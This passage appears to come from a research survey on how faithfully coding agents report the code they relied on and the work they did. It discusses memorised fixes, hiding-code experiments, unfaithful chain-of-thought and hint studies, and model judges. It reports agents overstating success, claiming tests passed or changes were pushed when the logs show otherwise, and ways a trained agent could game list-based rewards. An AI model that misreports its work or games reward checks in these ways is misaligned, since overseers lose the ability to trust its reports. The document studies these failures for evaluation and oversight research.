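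Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, looked for memorised fixes in finished patches. They took 300 security flaws in C and C++ programs and compared the models' repairs with those of the developers. Their similarity score, DiffBLEU, is a weighted sum:

```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × matching tokens in the two patches
         + 0.3 × the same, with more weight on programming keywords
         + 0.2 × matching control flow around the changes
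         + 0.2 × matching data flow around the changes
```

The score treats added and removed lines separately and ignores comments and the wording of error messages. The researchers labelled a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. The table gives the share of patches with this label when a model received only the vulnerable code and when it worked as an agent with the whole repository.

| Model and agent | Vulnerable code only | As an agent |
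|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents find surrounding code that triggers the model's memory. If so, reading and remembering are hard to separate, because the agent has to open the right file before it recalls the fix. A simpler explanation is that an agent can also compile the program and run the input that crashes it, so it should find the correct fix more often, and correct fixes for a missing bounds check tend to look alike. In the paper's example, from the image library OpenEXR, the agent added the same check in the same place as the developers, but also changed a loop limit that they had left alone. A model might do that whether it partly remembered the fix or worked it out.

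The researchers checked their threshold by hand and found no false positives. But a person comparing two patches can judge only how similar they are, not how the second was produced. Repairs by programmers who had never seen the originals would be a useful comparison.

Two other studies suggest that patches rarely come from memory alone. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), which shares *PatchBench*'s concern, found that many patches stopped the reported crash but failed the developers' tests, which exact copies of the developers' fixes would have passed. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes models that remembered a patch but applied it in the wrong place because they had misjudged where the bug was. In such a case, the patch relies on the listed code for its position but not for its content, which comes from memory.

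Besides memory, error messages can also influence a patch without appearing in the listed code. *PatchBench* gave each agent a crash report with the chain of functions that were running when the program failed. Codex changed a function in that chain in 81% of its patches. Even in the 92 tasks where the developers had made their repair outside the chain, 64% of Codex's patches changed a function in it and stopped the reported crash. The crash report probably led Codex to those functions, but *ContextBench* instructs agents in its template to leave error messages out of their lists.

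### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers who study explanations of model behaviour commonly distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). Agent A's list is plausible but unfaithful if it presents the helper's definition as the basis of the patch.

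According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people can't test an explanation's faithfulness by judging how good it looks, since someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct, because an explanation should be able to describe a mistake. For example, the agent working on Django's time zone bug overlooked the SQLite and Oracle code. A faithful list would have named the MySQL code behind its incomplete patch, and would have scored poorly against the gold context. If the agent had added the other two folders to its list afterwards, the list would have scored better but been less faithful.

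The same paper recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation is much simpler than the process it describes and a critic can always find a mismatch. For a context report, the useful measure is how strongly the patch depended on each listed region, compared with other code the agent read.

### Removing the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of this kind for models that classify a text and highlight the words behind their answer. Let *x* be the text, *r* the highlighted words, and *m*(*x*)ⱼ the probability that the model gives to its original answer *j* after reading *x*. Then:

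```
comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ - m(x without r)ⱼ
sufficiency       = m(x)ⱼ - m(r alone)ⱼ
```

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Without the highlighted words its confidence falls to 40%, and with only those words it is 85%. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both support the explanation. (The second name is confusing, because a low value means that the words were sufficient.)

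Removing any words may affect a model's output, so DeYoung and colleagues also removed words at random for comparison. On film reviews, removing the words that a method called LIME had rated as important lowered the model's confidence by 0.19, averaged over removals of different sizes, while random removal lowered it by 0.06.

A coding agent doesn't report a probability for its patch, but a researcher can estimate one by running the agent many times. The experiment would go like this:

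1. Save the state of a run just before the agent first opens any of the listed lines.
2. Continue from that state many times with the whole repository visible.
3. Do the same with the listed lines hidden from everything the harness displays.
4. Do the same with an equal number of other lines hidden, chosen from code that the agent had opened but not listed.
5. Do the same with only the listed lines visible.
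6. Apply each patch to the original repository and count the runs that produced the same repair as before.

The hidden lines have to stay on disk so that the program still works and an agent that remembers a fix can still apply it. Starting from a saved state keeps the earlier part of the run identical. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* with agents that operated a chemistry simulator. On 131 questions, they stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued each run in two ways. The model answered 71.2% correctly when it received the simulator's report directly, and 61.8% when it had to open the report itself. Both versions started from the same simulation, so the calculation could not explain the difference.

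The following invented numbers show how the experiment could distinguish the two agents described at the beginning of this section. Each row shows how many of 100 runs produced the same repair.

| Code the agent can see | Agent A (remembers the fix) | Agent B (works it out) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 72 | 72 |
| All except the listed lines | 70 | 31 |
| All except the unlisted control lines | 71 | 66 |
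| Only the listed lines | 72 | 64 |

For Agent B, comprehensiveness is 0.72 − 0.31, or 0.41. Hiding the control lines causes a drop of only 0.06, so the drop from hiding the listed lines is 0.35 larger, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.48. Agent B's patch depends on the listed code. For Agent A, the drop is 0.02 when the listed lines are hidden and 0.01 when the control lines are hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

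Agent A gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 because it could write the patch without seeing any code. A test that only checks whether the listed code is enough to write the patch therefore can't detect a remembered fix. *ContextBench* and *SWE-Explore* both ran this kind of test, but neither tested what happens when the selected code is hidden.

### Complications with hiding code

Hiding the faulty line is a poor test. An agent has to find that line to replace it, so hiding it can stop almost any repair, wherever the agent got the idea for it. A list that names only the function the patch changes would therefore pass easily. Hiding each entry separately is more informative, especially for entries the patch does not touch, such as a helper function or a setting in another file.

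Duplicated information causes the opposite error. When the agent in the requests example searched for `sessions.py`, it found one copy in the source folder and another in the build folder. If the harness hid only the first, the agent could read the second and write the same patch, so the code would seem unimportant. The same error can occur if a model remembers a fix and also reads enough code to work it out. Hiding the code then shows that the agent could write the patch without it, but the agent may still have used it in the original run.

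Besides having the right length, the control lines should contain similar kinds of code to the listed lines, at a similar distance from the edit. If the listed lines define functions and the control lines are comments or imports, the experiment mostly measures the difference between those kinds of code. Removing lines can also leave an odd-looking gap in the file, which an agent may spend its time investigating. Changing the code instead of removing it avoids this problem but introduces others.

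### Less code and the same results

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, removed code from the input of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 70 SWE-bench Verified tasks. These were all the tasks whose official fix changed at least two files, except one with a broken test environment. The model had no tools and wrote its edits in a single pass, with up to two more tries if an edit failed to apply. It always received code from the files the developers changed, in one of three forms.

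| Code in the input | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The whole files | 19 of 70 |
| The code to be edited, plus outlines of the rest | 23 of 70 |
| The code to be edited, with the rest deleted | 25 of 70 |

Deleting the surrounding code did no measurable harm. The two shorter versions also showed the model where to make its changes, which may have helped it and makes them harder to compare with whole files. Comparing outlines with deletion avoids this problem, and their results differed by two tasks, which is well within chance.

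Sam-Bodden then repeated the third condition with identical inputs at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. The model solved 23 tasks this time, down from 25, and six of the 70 outcomes (about 9%) changed. The totals imply that four tasks went from solved to unsolved and two went the other way, so 16% of the initial successes became failures with nothing hidden. A researcher who saw an agent succeed, hid a region, reran the agent once and saw it fail could easily mistake this noise for reliance on that region.

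Agents that choose their own commands probably vary even more, since an early difference can change the rest of a run. Ten runs per condition would be too few. If seven runs produced the same repair with the control lines hidden and three did with the listed lines hidden, the interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 0.8. The invented example needed 400 runs to test one list from one agent, so this kind of experiment is better suited to studying a sample of lists than to checking every submission.

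The finding about surrounding code is also limited to models that cannot look up more code. An agent might need the rest of a file to decide which function to edit, whereas Sam-Bodden had already chosen the function for the model.

### Changing the code instead

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, altered code while agents were working on it. They identified the important regions of each task from the code that several earlier runs had read or edited. Another agent then wrote a small, believable edit that conflicted with the task, to be placed near those regions. When the agent under test reached that code, the harness applied the edit and usually added a message from a simulated user.

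Across nine models and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this lowered the share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points on average. When the edits came without a message, the four models tested lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points. Interruption alone does not explain the losses, because seven models lost an average of 0.1 points when the edits fitted the task without solving it, compared with 7.2 points for the same models under conflicting edits.

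The models with the largest losses did not necessarily rely most on the altered code, because Tan and colleagues kept only edits that made even the official fix fail. An agent that wrote the official fix from memory without looking at the altered lines would therefore fail the tests, while one that read them carefully could remove the conflict and pass. GPT 5.5 lost just 1.3 points, and in a smaller sample of runs it acted against the last edit 90% of the time. By contrast, among the runs that failed on tasks the models had solved before, 63.3% ended with the conflicting code still active. A failed test does not show whether the agent overlooked the edit or trusted it.

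A test of reliance should therefore compare what the agents wrote, not only whether the tests passed. The most useful change to the code is one that has to show up in the patch if the agent used that code. The chemistry study contains an accidental example, in which the simulator's official report gave a pH of 2.751 and a file that the agent had set up itself gave 2.75065. Agents that answered 2.750 had truncated the second number, which shows that they had used their own file. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, three GPT models did not open the official report in 42% to 60% of runs when they had to open it themselves.

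A researcher could do something similar with the requests library by renaming `to_native_string` to `as_text` throughout the agent's copy. An agent that calls `as_text` in its patch must have taken the name from the repository, while one that calls `to_native_string` most likely remembered it. But the agent could find the new name in the import at the top of `sessions.py` without reading the function's definition. To test whether it read the definition, the researcher could also add a required argument, which a correct call would have to include. The agent might still copy that argument from another call, so the researcher would need a function that nothing else calls.

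Chen and colleagues renamed things on a much larger scale. Their software translates file names and the project's own function and class names in everything an agent sees, and translates the agent's commands back, so the program runs as before. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, becomes `LedgerSuite`. Renaming alone lowered three models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. When the researchers also reworded the bug reports, reordered the definitions in files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did, four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

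The changes might have made the code harder to work with. To check this, the researchers tried them on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of these tasks both with and without the changes, although it had lost 11.2 points on the older ones. That supports the view that familiar names had helped it with bugs it might have seen. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks, so the test could have missed a moderate loss.

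In one example from this study, an agent fixed a Django bug in 37 actions when the code had its original names. With the new names, it needed 217 actions, searched widely and read tests and configuration files, but ended with the same patch. Because the names affected the agent's search but not its patch, a list of the code essential for the patch might be identical in both runs, even though the lists of code examined would differ greatly.

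The file path at the top of each entry can itself influence an agent. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-14B found the faulty file for 62.3% of 300 issues with the original paths, and for 42.0% when the researchers changed only the displayed paths. A context report uses the path to locate the code, but the file's name may have influenced the agent as much as its contents did.

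### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Removal tests take a lot of resources, so it would be convenient if models could report what influenced them. Researchers have tested whether they can mostly by using multiple-choice questions. They add a hint to a question, see whether the model changes its answer to match, and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. This works because the researchers know what caused the change.

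An early study of this kind was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one experiment, the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt was option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but gave other reasons for their choice. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

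Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but they still don't always acknowledge the hints they use. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Lie to Me* itself tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

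Whether researchers find an acknowledgement can depend on where they look. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes how open-weight reasoning models can acknowledge a hint in their thinking text but leave it out of their final answer. A context report is part of what an agent submits, so it resembles the answer more than the thinking. If the same gap exists for code, an agent's working notes may reveal influences that its list leaves out.

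Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on ordinary questions. For example, some models gave the same answer to two questions that call for opposite answers, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not perfectly so.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied citations in answers that a model writes with a set of documents at hand. Such citations are closer to a list of code. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on the document. A model may instead form the answer from what it already believes and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment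 were unfaithful. The argument about region R makes the mistake of treating correctness as faithfulness, with code in place of documents.

### From stated reasoning to lists of lines

None of these experiments tested context reports, so their percentages do not carry over directly. The hint studies looked for influences that a model failed to mention. The equivalent error in a context report is leaving out code that shaped the patch. A report can also list code that had no influence, and a model that often fails to mention hints will not necessarily make this second error often. The citation study covers the second error, so its result is more relevant here.

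The models in Anthropic's study may also have had more reason to hide the hints. Some hints amounted to cheating, such as an answer the model had supposedly obtained without permission. An agent that read `utils.py` has nothing comparable to hide. However, the list gives an agent no way to disclose that it remembered a fix.

The tasks also differ. A model can often answer a general question without any documents, but a patch has to fit the names and structure of a particular program. A model can hardly get these right in code it has never seen without reading it, so a list that matches the log is better evidence that the agent relied on the listed code there than it is for a famous open-source bug. Even then, it is only evidence that the agent used something in the listed regions, which might be one function name in 300 lines.

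Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. A 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues did this and found that models often reached the right answer anyway. The test requires the reasoning to come before the answer, so it can't be used on the final list, which the agent writes after the patch. The list can't have influenced the patch, though it can still correctly describe how the agent produced it.

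The wide range in *Lie to Me* is another reason not to apply one figure to all agents. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers can measure faithfulness only indirectly, and that their conclusions change with the task and the model. To find out how far an agent's lists reflect its reliance on code, a developer would have to hide or alter listed code for that agent, using its usual prompt, and repeat the test after switching models.

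## How accurate agents' accounts of their own work are

The context report is more comparable to a work report than to hints or citations. A work report is the free-text message in which an agent describes what it did and achieved. The same models write both reports from the same conversation, although a work report usually contains much broader claims.

### False claims in work reports

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and ended up with 16,118. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so misreporting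 may not have become more common overall.

The study could only count false claims that a developer noticed and objected to. Agents seldom raised the problem themselves. Only 9.33% of all episodes ended with a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how often work reports contain false claims, including claims no one objected to. They randomly drew 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and took one report from each session that had one. After they removed messages that were not work reports or that they could not classify, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool output that preceded it, and another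 checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if this record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, but not merely because a test was missing.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. The true share could be higher, because some claims could not be settled from the record and did not count against a report. Reports contained almost six checkable claims on average, and the researchers' later results imply a lower rate per claim, with about one in five unfaithful.

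To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues drew a separate set from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' cases of misreporting. They kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error. This left 395 claims, and they could classify 339 of them.

| Kind of error | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some of the page's controls were unchanged |
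| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do items, when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why an audio player was silent, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on" a proposed change that had closed an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had errors of more than one kind.

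One agent overstated its success when updating a pull request. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy that the pull request drew from. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

In another case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". The only such line was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean". Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error. The line showed only that the check had run, so the agent misreported what it had observed.

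The two agents did carry out the merge, the tests and the check, so a developer looking for signs of real activity would have found plenty. Correcting such errors took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes.

### What work reports leave out

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the final message of each SWE-chat session with the log. They matched each claim in the message to at most one action, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A model that tried to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken from the message alone had an average F1 score of 0.20.

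These figures mostly reflect how short the messages are. The median session had 59 actions and the median message had four claims, so even a perfect message of that length could match only about 7% of the actions. One claim may also summarise ten related edits. In a session with several requests, the final message may cover only the last of them, while the log covers them all. A developer would not want a message that listed every action, so it matters more whether agents leave out important actions than how many they leave out.

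Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for one such bias, a tendency to describe the plan instead of the work. They sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the order of the types:

```
lean towards plan = share of the report that fits the plan, in order
                  - share of the report that fits the log, in order
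```

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes the edit and stops, but reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log. The lean is the share of reported steps found in the plan minus the share found in the log, so here it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions the median lean was zero, so reports did not generally fit the plan better than the work. But the lean increased as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this pattern comes from the formula, because the lean can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. In the sessions with the largest departures, reports typically did fit the abandoned plan better than the work,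 which is more telling than the correlation. The comparison uses six broad types and about four claims per message, so this result gives reason to suspect that agents report their plans as fact but does not prove it.

One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched test files but never ran a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push command.

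### Models as judges of work reports

Checking hundreds of reports against their logs takes people a long time, so researchers would like models to do it. Yang and colleagues built a judge for this, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. Given a work report and the log up to that point, it splits the report into checkable claims, compares each with the log, and gives a verdict with a reason and the relevant excerpts. Its instructions draw on the four kinds of error in the table above.

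For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material with the simple prompt "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods by macro-F1 on 2,356 claims that people had labelled. Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones, so a judge can't score well just by accepting every claim.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple prompt |
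|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

These rates imply that the set contained roughly 480 unfaithful claims, of which FaithDetector missed about 60 and the simple prompt nearly 200. But the simple prompt did not require a verdict on every claim, and any claim the model did not mention counted as accepted. Some of FaithDetector's lead may therefore come from checking the report claim by claim rather than from what the researchers had learned about typical errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate these effects, and that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes.

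FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent reported that `npm install` had created the file `package-lock.json`. The file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector rejected it because the agent had not looked at the folder afterwards.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge made the opposite error, with most of its mistakes favouring the agent. The researchers used simple rules to match claims with actions, and used a model to judge the claims the rules could not match. To test the model, they labelled 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model agreed with 56% of their labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, not far above chance. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims they had labelled as unsupported by the log, but rejected only 7 of the 36 supported ones. They therefore drew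 no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims.

The two judges had different instructions and material, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge received only the claims that rules could not settle, which were presumably harder. The results still show that model judges can differ greatly in how reliably they check reports. A judge that accepts more than half of the unsupported claims will make agents look far more honest than they are, and readers can't tell this from its results. Anyone who uses a model to grade reports should first compare it with hand labels on the same kind of claim, and should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately, because an overall accuracy figure would hide a bias towards accepting claims.

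A second check can also help. Tang and colleagues' first pass with GPT-5.4 produced 29,896 supposed episodes. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quoted evidence supported each one and discarded 46%. Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

A program can check some claims without a judge. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and harness six small coding tasks, three times each. A program then used counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare the final messages with the command logs. It looked for runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, did not mention a destructive command, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations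 never did. The tasks were short, and with 18 runs each, the differences between products could easily be due to chance. Some of the flagged runs involved an omission rather than a false statement. But the method costs little to repeat, and its errors do not depend on how persuasive a message is.

### What carries over to context reports

A context report is a list of paths and line ranges, so an agent cannot use it to make the most common kind of false claim, such as "Done" or "All tests pass." A program can check the list against the log, so no model has to decide what the agent meant.

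However, the list contains no false claims about results only because it doesn't cover results. The agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository could have submitted a perfect list of the code behind its merge. A developer would still need the log or the work report to find out which tests the agent ran, what they returned and where the changes went, so a context report can accompany a work report but not replace it.

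Two of the rarer errors in Yang and colleagues' set could still occur in a list. In 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%), the agent misstated whether or when it had done something, or what an action had changed. An agent that listed a file it never opened would be making a similar error. In 3 claims (0.9%), the agent named the wrong source for a piece of information. Similarly, an agent might cite a function as the basis for a fix it had remembered.

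These low shares may greatly understate how common such errors are, because all 339 claims were ones that a user had challenged. A user soon notices that a program still crashes, but has little reason to suspect that the agent never read a function it mentions. Because the sample includes only challenged claims, and because most of the errors in work reports concern success, the 37.24% figure does not show how many context reports contain a false entry.

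The tendency to leave things out is more likely to carry over, because the agents that searched for vulnerabilities also left out most of the needed code they had opened.

### Whether reviewers use such records well

An accurate record helps only if someone reads it and draws the right conclusions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at one large company. The developers rarely followed the log while an agent worked. Afterwards, many relied on shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the summary of changes for anything odd. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

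Evidence from SWE-chat suggests that these shortcuts are risky. Agents there abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and the agent that updated the wrong repository had passed all 225 tests. However, the developers interviewed mostly gave their agents small tasks, for which a quick look may be enough.

Estes and colleagues report that most pull requests by agents receive no review, and that the reviews that do happen are often by other agents. They also cite *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), which examined 23,247 such requests. The most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", where the description claimed work that the patch did not contain. Projects were far less likely to accept requests with serious mismatches, which may be because some reviewers noticed them or because these requests had other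 faults.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better records help people find errors. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a technology company. The agent browsed websites to answer questions and did not write code. In the first study, participants had the full record of the agent's steps. One task was to compare ticket prices for an aquarium, and in six runs the agent could not find the price for children and made one up. Only three of the six participants who saw those runs noticed.

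In the second study, participants saw one of three summaries and judged whether the answer was right. One summary, a short text with phrases linked to screenshots of the evidence, resembled a context report. Participants who saw it recognised only 52% of the wrong answers. Some who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because they could see the relevant evidence. With the best summary, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants recognised 65%. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different questions.

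For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in a new interface. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record, a negligible difference. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record. With so few participants, the size of that effect is very uncertain. Still, a tidy list of evidence could do harm if it makes reviewers more confident in their mistakes. A context report looks just as tidy, and none of these studies tested how developers respond to one.

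Models that review patches have a similar difficulty. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave models patches written by coding agents and asked whether each solved its task. On an initial set of 32 runs, GPT-4.1 caught 3 of 11 bad patches when it saw only the patch. When the researchers added an organised but unchecked summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions, it caught 10 of the 11 but also rejected 18 of the 21 good patches. The summary had mainly made it more likely to reject patches, good or bad. A context report might not have that effect, because it does not suggest that anything is missing, but it is also organised evidence that nobody has checked.

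When Guo and colleagues added the results of the official tests, five of six models improved on both counts, and two correctly classified all 122 patches in a further set. These results are an upper limit, because the same tests also determined which patches counted as good. One of the bad patches was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a certain search option. The agent edited the right place and added a check, but the check accepted the number 1 because Python treats it as equal to true. A context report could have named exactly the right lines without revealing this mistake.

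Records of an agent's work can still help a reviewer find faults. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-5.6 Sol review three agents' solutions to 113 programming tasks. The same model had identified problems in the solutions by comparing them with reference versions, and the study counted how many of these problems the reviews found. Reviewers that saw the patch and the repository found 23.0% on average. Access to the full log raised this only to 25.9%, and it did not help in two of the six combinations of agent and review tool. A map of the log that linked each point to its evidence raised the figure to 30.4%. The agents' messages raised it to 29.0% and took less text.

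The messages could be useful even when they were wrong. In one task, an agent added a new way to convert data in the Python library cattrs, and wrote that it would still respect the conversion rules developers had set for their own types. A reviewer tested this claim by registering a rule that always returned 999. The new code ignored the rule and returned 1. The reviewer could have found the conversion code through a context report, but the report would not have contained the false claim that prompted the test.

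## What happens when agents are rewarded for the list

Developers could also use the list in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *ContextBench* offers its gold context as "an important intermediate signal for rewarding agent behavior", but the researchers did not train an agent with it. What an agent would learn depends on what the scoring program compares the list with.

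### Gold context, log or experiment

A reward for agreement with the gold context trains an agent to name the code that an annotator would mark. The marking takes the most work. At *ContextBench*'s pace of 40 minutes per task, 1,600 training tasks would take nearly 1,100 hours. An agent can still score well when its patch isn't grounded in that code, by inferring the list from its edits or from a fix it remembers. The honest answer in that case is an empty list, which the reward discourages by scoring it zero.

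Agreement with the log is much cheaper to score because it needs no annotators. It therefore also works on private code, although the program that reads the log has to be reliable. Rewarding agreement trains an agent to list only code that it opened, but the agent could satisfy this by listing a single opened line. If the reward also required completeness, the highest-scoring list would be a copy of the log, without the selection that makes a list useful. The log therefore works better as a condition than as a score. For example, a list could receive no reward if it includes any line the agent had not opened before its edit. Even then, an agent that remembers a fix can open the relevant function before editing, list it and receive the full reward.

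A reward for reliance would count only code whose removal changes the patch, which is closest to what a reader wants to know. However, it would take far too many runs to use at scale. Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained a small search model in *CODESCOUT* on 1,600 tasks with eight attempts at each, which makes 12,800 lists to score. The experiment with hidden code described earlier took 400 runs for one list, so scoring all of these would take about five million runs. Agents could also exploit this reward. If training included the runs with hidden code, an agent that remembered the fix could earn the reward by failing whenever the listed code was missing.

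### Why recall or precision alone fails

Agreement with the gold context can itself mean several things. Suppose the gold context is 40 lines of a 1,000-line file. F1 weights recall and precision equally, but some developers use a version that favours precision:

```
F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)
```

| Declared code | Recall | Precision | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
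| The whole file | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| One gold line | 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 60 lines, of which 24 are gold | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

An agent rewarded only for recall can get full marks by listing the whole file. Adding lines can never lower its score, so training favours long lists. Rewarding only precision favours short lists, because one safe line gets full marks and any further entry could lower the score. In the requests example, the bug report quoted the faulty line, so an agent could find its number with one search and list nothing else. Both combined scores rank the 60-line list far above the whole file or the single line.

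Search systems differ this much in practice. Sutawika and colleagues compare two systems that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find the files that a repair had to change. RepoSearcher had a recall of 89% and a precision of 20%, while RepoNavigator had a recall of 72% and a precision of 76%. A reward based only on recall would score RepoSearcher higher, although its F1 was 32% and RepoNavigator's was 73%.

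A long list lowers an agent's F1 score less when more of the code is relevant. An average *ContextBench* task has about 460 gold lines in four files. If each file had 1,000 lines, an agent that identified the right four and listed them in full would get an F1 of 0.21, about the average for SWE-agent's lists.

### Models trained to find code

Several teams have trained models with rewards of this kind. The models search a repository and return a list of locations to a separate coding agent, which then opens the code and writes the patch.

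The company Cognition built one for its coding products. As Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, explain, they chose a list of files and line ranges over a written summary because a summary is hard to grade and can mislead the agent that reads it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastContext*, trained a model to return the same kind of list, while Sutawika and colleagues' model names files, modules (mostly classes) and functions. *CodeGrep* started with files and line ranges but dropped the line ranges from the reward in its third version. The main parts of the four rewards are:

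```
SWE-grep       average of weighted F1 for files and for lines
CODESCOUT      F1 files + F1 modules + F1 functions
FastContext    F1 files + F1 lines + search bonus - format penalty
CodeGrep (v3)  F0.5 files
```

Pan and colleagues evaluate their model with F0.5 and presumably use the same weighting in their reward. FastContext adds a bonus for running several searches at once and penalizes lists that are empty, malformed or longer than 20 entries.

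Adding a file score to a line score weakens the protection against long lists. Under FastContext's two F1 terms, listing the whole file in the example above would score 1.08 out of 2, because an agent gets half the available reward just for naming the right file. The 60-line list would still score higher, at 1.48.

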